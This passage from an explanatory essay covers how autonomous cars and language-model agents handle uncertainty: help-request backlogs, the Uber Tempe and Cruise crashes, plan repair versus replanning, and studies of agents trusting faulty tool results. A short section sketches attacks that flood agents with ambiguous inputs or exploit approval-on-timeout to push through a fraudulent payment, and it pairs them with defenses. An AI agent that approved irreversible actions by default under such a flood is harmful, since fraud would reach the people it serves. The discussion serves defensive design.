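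### Capacity for caution

Planning for an average number of requests for help works only if the requests are independent. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, for an average of ten requests a minute. If the cars are independent, enough staff for 20 requests a minute would fall short in fewer than one minute in 500. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time, so that calculation no longer holds. Shared errors undermine voting in the same way.

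Backlogs also build up quickly. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. The waiting cars may then block others, making new requests more likely. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage.

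The threshold for asking should therefore rise with the length of the queue. Suppose a wrong crossing is 100 times as bad as each minute of blocking an intersection. Under Chow's rule, the car should ask when its chance of error exceeds 1% if the wait is one minute, or 15% if the wait is 15 minutes. A car that uses the one-minute threshold during a blackout will ask far too often.

An agent that asks for help also needs a time limit and a default action in case no reply comes. The default should be the action with the least expected harm. At a dark traffic signal, that may be crossing slowly under the four-way-stop rule or pulling out of the traffic lane. For an agent waiting to confirm a payment, it is not paying. Stopping is not always a safe default. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and in 2023 a car from the company Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

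Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests from its cars. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars in such a region no longer need to ask before crossing. One instruction to the fleet replaces hundreds of separate replies. However, a wrong instruction would misdirect every car at once.

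Regulators have also begun to set capacity requirements. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. But Waymo cars were involved in gridlock in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, possibly for different reasons. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

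### Requests that an attacker causes

An attacker could presumably create such a backlog on purpose. Covering a few traffic lights or placing odd objects in the road might make many cars ask for help, and thousands of ambiguous emails might do the same to office agents. The attacker would not have to make any agent act wrongly, because the delays caused by the agents' caution would do the damage. Agents that are more sensitive to instability are easier to attack this way.

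Attackers could also exploit the default action. If a system approved any request that went unanswered for ten minutes, an attacker could submit a fraudulent payment and flood the reviewers with other requests until the time ran out. A system should therefore never treat the lack of an answer as approval for an irreversible action.

Some defenses would work against both accidents and attacks. A system can group requests that appear to have the same cause and answer them together, limit how many requests any one source can trigger, and handle the most dangerous cases first. It can also treat a surge of uncertainty across many agents as a warning, as Waymo's new alerts do.

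## Carrying a plan forward when the interpretation changes

An agent is often partway through a plan when its interpretation changes, and it then has to decide how much of its earlier work still holds. It acts on a mistake if it keeps too much, and loses information it needs if it discards too much. The Uber test car's software made the second error in Tempe.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at a place without a crosswalk. The test car was approaching at about 45 mph under the software's control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists how the software labeled the woman and where it expected her to go:

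| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
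| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and treated them as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which left only one position, too few to calculate a speed.

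At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking or steering than the design allowed. The software then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. The pause worked much like a persistence filter, and the car covered about 19 of the last 22 meters during it.

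After the pause, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out emergency braking when braking could no longer prevent a crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, up to the system's limit of 7 m/s² and with the braking force building as fast as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

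Changing labels were only part of the problem. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had a full second of positions to use. It still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The assigned goal seems to have outweighed her observed movement. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it kept labeling as a pedestrian, and it never labeled her as one.

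The flicker came early enough to be a useful warning. The label had already changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back by 4.2 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 meters away, and moderate braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 67 meters. But nobody has published how many harmless objects flickered in the same way, so it is unclear how often braking in response to flicker would have been unnecessary.

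NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) attributes the crash mainly to the operator rather than the software. It gives the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the impaired pedestrian's choice of where to cross. The investigators also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

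Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. When the company replayed the crash data through the new version, the software recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the past positions contributed.

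### Motion does not depend on the label

A small example shows what a tracker loses when it resets. Three measurements, one second apart, put an object 8.0, 6.6 and 5.2 meters from the car's lane. The software labels it "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". The object has covered 2.8 meters in two seconds, so it is moving at 1.4 m/s, a walking pace, and will reach the lane in

5.2 / 1.4 ≈ 3.7 seconds

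This calculation doesn't use any of the labels. A tracker that resets whenever the label changes has only the object's current distance, 5.2 meters, and predicts that the object will stay there.

The estimate also tolerates some measurement error. If each position has a standard deviation of 0.2 meters, the standard deviation of the speed is 0.2 × √2 / 2, or 0.14 m/s. Speeds within one standard deviation of the estimate give an arrival time of 3.4 to 4.1 seconds, which is precise enough to start slowing down.

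Labels still help predict what the object might do next. A pedestrian can stop within a step, while a cyclist needs several meters. The system should therefore base its forecast on the measured motion and use the label to adjust it.

Keeping the history can also cause errors. If one person disappears behind a parked van at 8.0 meters from the lane and another comes out at 5.2 meters, joining the two records makes them look like one person walking toward the road. The tracker should then allow for either one person or two until further measurements show which is correct.

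### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco misinterpreted a crash and responded in a way that caused harm, whereas the car in Tempe had responded late because its interpretation kept changing. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped with her underneath.

According to Cruise, the software misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reports that the car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It finally stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel, not the woman. Without that detection,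 it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over was a fallback action, meant to lower the risk after a collision, but the software chose it based on a mistaken interpretation. A fallback action also needs to be acceptable under the other plausible interpretations, as staying put for a few seconds would have been. If moving with a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, then under Chow's rule the car should wait that minute as long as the chance that someone is there is at least 0.01%.

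As in Tempe, the software had also lost earlier information. It had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds, but its tracking became intermittent after the first car hit her and ended just before the second impact. Someone who was a few feet away a moment ago is probably still nearby, even if no sensor detects a person. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate everyone around and underneath it before moving, and should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design in which the car moved so soon after a collision.

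### Keeping what still holds

The two crashes suggest a general procedure for an agent whose interpretation may change:

1. Store observations separately from labels, so that positions, times and tool results stay on record whatever the agent takes them to mean.
2. Keep several interpretations, each with a weight. New evidence changes the weights but doesn't erase the history.
3. Record which interpretations each step of the plan depends on.
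4. When the weights change, keep the steps that suit every live interpretation.
5. Recheck the other steps, and every later step that uses their results.
6. Work out where the actions already under way will lead, and plan from there.

Bayes' rule gives the new weights in the second step. Suppose an agent gives "vehicle" a weight of 0.5, "bicycle" 0.3 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and then sees the object move 1.4 meters sideways in a second. If that movement has a probability of 0.02 for a vehicle in its lane, 0.1 for a bicycle and 0.6 for a pedestrian, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.01, 0.03 and 0.12. Dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.75. A label from the classifier can enter the calculation in the same way, as further evidence with a known error rate.

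The last step matters because a plan takes time to make and carry out. A car moving at 20 m/s travels six meters in the 0.3 seconds it needs to compute a new path. In Tempe, the plan to steer around the pedestrian became useless in that same amount of time. An office agent has a similar problem when its interpretation changes after it has sent a payment but before the bank has confirmed the transfer. The agent should assume the payment may have gone through, and check before sending another.

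In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) tested the steps about dependencies using agents whose users change their minds. In one example, an agent has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results remain valid. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because it was applied to the old list. The user's wishes about ratings haven't changed, so an agent that looks at the rating step alone will wrongly keep its result. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own requirements can always avoid both reusing outdated results and redoing valid ones.

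The remedy is to ask the language model only what kind of change this is, and to have ordinary code follow the recorded dependencies. On 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases, an agent that kept all its earlier results was right only 67% of the time. Starting over was always right and used 119 units on average. Following the dependencies with perfect knowledge of the change was also always right and used 68 units, 43% fewer. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible reduction when it judged each step separately, and 90% on a sample of reworded requests when it was asked only for the kind of change.

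When an agent's judgments are unstable, relying on a single question is risky because one wrong answer affects the whole plan. However, asking that question several times and comparing the answers takes little effort. The agent should also set outdated results aside instead of deleting them, in case its interpretation changes back.

The method needs a complete record of what each step depended on. If the agent doesn't know a step's dependencies, Chowdhury recommends treating it as dependent on everything, which is safe but wastes work. Discarding a result also doesn't undo its side effects, such as an email the agent has already sent.

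An old interpretation may also continue to influence an agent through the text in its context, even after the agent has corrected its plan. In one of Chowdhury's tests with 120 runs of GPT-5, agents that kept their completed work and full message history succeeded 11% of the time, no better than starting over. Agents that kept the work but replaced the history with a summary of what was done and what remained succeeded 52% of the time.

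### Planning over all interpretations at once

In principle, an agent need not choose an interpretation at all. It can treat its situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to each possible state s of the world. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

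b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts how the world will have changed, and the factor P(o | s′, a) corrects that prediction in light of the observation. The agent then takes the action that achieves the highest value in

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where R is the immediate reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The second term covers everything that could happen afterwards, including what the agent would learn, for example from the better view that a car gets by slowing down.

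Such a plan can stay the same when the more likely interpretation changes. Suppose the probability that a person is about to cross wavers between 45% and 55%. A planner that acts on the more likely interpretation brakes, releases the brakes and brakes again. If braking is assigned a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a person a loss of 1,000, not braking has an expected loss of 450 to 550, so a planner that uses the probabilities brakes throughout.

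Exact planning of this kind is rarely practical. With three actions and four possible observations, each step can go 12 ways, and ten steps can go 12¹⁰ ways, or about 62 billion. Approximate methods sample only some of these sequences. But Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, point out that POMDP solvers need a complete model specified by hand. A missing possibility is particularly harmful because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Uber's designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks, and more accurate calculations over the same possibilities would not have corrected that. An agent should therefore reserve some probability for interpretations missing from its model.

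### When to reconsider

Planning for every possibility takes too much computation, so agents usually settle on a plan and reconsider it occasionally. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that human intentions serve this purpose. An intention commits a person to a course of action in a way that even a strong desire does not. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday stops weighing other plans for Friday, starts thinking about tickets, and lets other people rely on the trip.

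Committing to a plan can be valuable even if the plan is no better than its alternatives. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor with equally good exits ten steps away in both directions. If it sticks to its first choice, it gets out in ten steps. If it chooses a direction at random before every step, it takes 100 steps on average. The extra steps come only from changing direction. Hysteresis reduces them by requiring a clear advantage before the agent switches.

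*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. The agents pursued targets that appeared and disappeared on a simulated grid called Tileworld. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. When planning took time, bold agents did better in a slowly changing world and cautious agents did better in a fast-changing one.

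A simple model shows why. The target is ten steps away, and reconsidering takes half as long as a step. A bold agent wastes any steps it takes after the target disappears, while a cautious one wastes only the time it spends reconsidering.

| Chance per step that the target disappears | Steps wasted by a bold agent | Steps wasted by a cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 2.2 |

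If reconsidering took no time and the cautious agent's judgments were reliable, it would waste nothing in either world. But an agent whose judgment flips at random can behave like the one in the corridor, and reconsidering more often makes the problem worse.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it can't know that in advance. A flip in its interpretation is an easily detected clue that the plan may need to change. The flip is a better reason to reconsider when some of the remaining steps depend on the interpretation, which the agent can also check using the recorded dependencies.

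### Repairing a plan or making a new one

Once an agent decides that its plan no longer works, it can repair the broken part or start again. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two by adapting an existing planning program to modify an old plan and measuring how much of that plan survived. Repair preserved more of it and could also be faster than planning from scratch. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that, in one set of runs, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step and replanning changed 66.0%. But it also cites an older proof by Nebel and Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing a plan is no more efficient than starting over.

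Tewari's own paper derives when each option is better. Repair wins if

c_R + Δ + σ·D_R < c_P + σ·D_P

where c_R and c_P are the costs of computing a repair and a new plan, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, and D_R and D_P are the numbers of actions that each option changes. The stability price, σ, is the cost of each change to people or other agents who rely on the old plan.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight on a planned trip. Repairing the plan changes one booking, but the resulting trip is worth $150 less to the traveler than the best new plan, which changes seven. Let σ be the cost of each changed booking in fees and trouble. If the cost of computation is negligible, repair is better when 150 + σ < 7σ, or when σ is more than $25.

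The damage also depends on how the plan's steps are connected. If one of n steps, chosen at random, fails, the agent has to recheck an average of 1 + R/n steps, where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a chain of ten steps, R is 45 and the average is 5.5. In five separate chains of two steps each, R is 5 and the average is 1.5. An agent that is unsure of its interpretation can therefore limit the damage from a change by keeping branches separate and leaving the steps that depend on the interpretation until last.

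In Tewari's model, repair is best when little of the plan is affected, and replanning is best when much of it is. If the damage is too deep for repair to be worthwhile and a new plan isn't worth the effort either, the agent should abandon the goal or pass it to a person. The model assumes that a new plan is always the best one available, so it implies that if replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. If the new plan rests on a judgment that may flip back a minute later, the agent has another reason to wait, because it could end up changing all seven bookings twice.

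*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on simulated trips that had lost a flight, hotel or attraction. The replanner used a language model to extract the traveler's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new trip. The repair system used no language model. It reworked the smallest part of the plan it could and widened the repair if that failed. In the third system, a language model edited the itinerary directly. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. Its figures for the number of changes and the share of the plan kept include only successful repairs.

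| | Replanning | Repair | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Changes to the itinerary | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the old plan kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Success, two or three disruptions at once | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes to the itinerary | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of the old plan kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

With one disruption, replanning and repair were equally successful, so repair was better for anyone who wanted to keep their bookings. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded slightly more often. This fits the idea that a badly disrupted plan is better replaced than repaired, though the cases with one disruption and those with several used different trips. The repair system also ran out of time on 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions. The replanner was not told to preserve the old trip, and might have changed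 much less of it if it had been.

### Replanning in language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents suggest that how far an agent should commit to a plan depends on how good its assumptions are. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of acting when much of the environment is hidden. Aggressive agents guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. Conservative agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. In one test, the agents had to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected.

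Both kinds of agent usually solved similar shares of the problems. Without information about the layout, aggressive agents tried far more impossible moves than conservative agents and made only slightly fewer calls to the language model. When given statistics on which rooms tended to be adjacent, they made about 40% fewer calls than conservative agents, but still had more failed moves. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning when the agent has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, and conservative planning otherwise.

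The statistics in this test were accurate because the researchers calculated them from the test problems. The models often treated them as facts, so wrong statistics could do considerable harm. One compromise was to start aggressively and become conservative after a certain number of failures. Agents that wrote their own plans of this kind made fewer failed moves than aggressive agents and used about as many calls.

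*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that an agent's behavior varied less between runs when it was told to commit to a strategy than when it was given an unrelated text of the same length, but found no evidence that the instruction improved accuracy. Like a low temperature, such an instruction may remove the variation that would signal a problem without correcting the errors.

Replanning helps when the agent has learned something new. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that the share of plans that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% when agents revised them after exploring a website. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals, presumably because the new plans fit what the site allowed. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) proposes that an agent should replan only when the expected improvement outweighs both the computation and the instability that too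 much replanning causes.

An agent also has to notice that its plan has failed. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a series of software tools and made one tool fail on its first use. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong result. In both cases, calling it again would have worked. The last column shows the effect of instructions that warned agents about such failures.

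| Tasks completed | No failure | Error message | Wrong result | Wrong result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% |

The models often recovered from error messages but rarely from wrong results, mostly because they trusted the results. Larger models did better, but as model size increased, success improved 3.66 times more slowly on tasks with failures than on tasks without them.

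Calling a tool twice and comparing the results would expose a one-time fault of this kind, just as resampling exposes an unstable answer. It would not expose a tool that returns the same wrong result every time. Zhu and colleagues also tested tasks with this repeated fault, and Claude completed 6.0% of them and Gemini 9.0%. An agent can catch such a fault only by checking the result against another source or by noticing that it is impossible, such as a shop having a negative number of items in stock.
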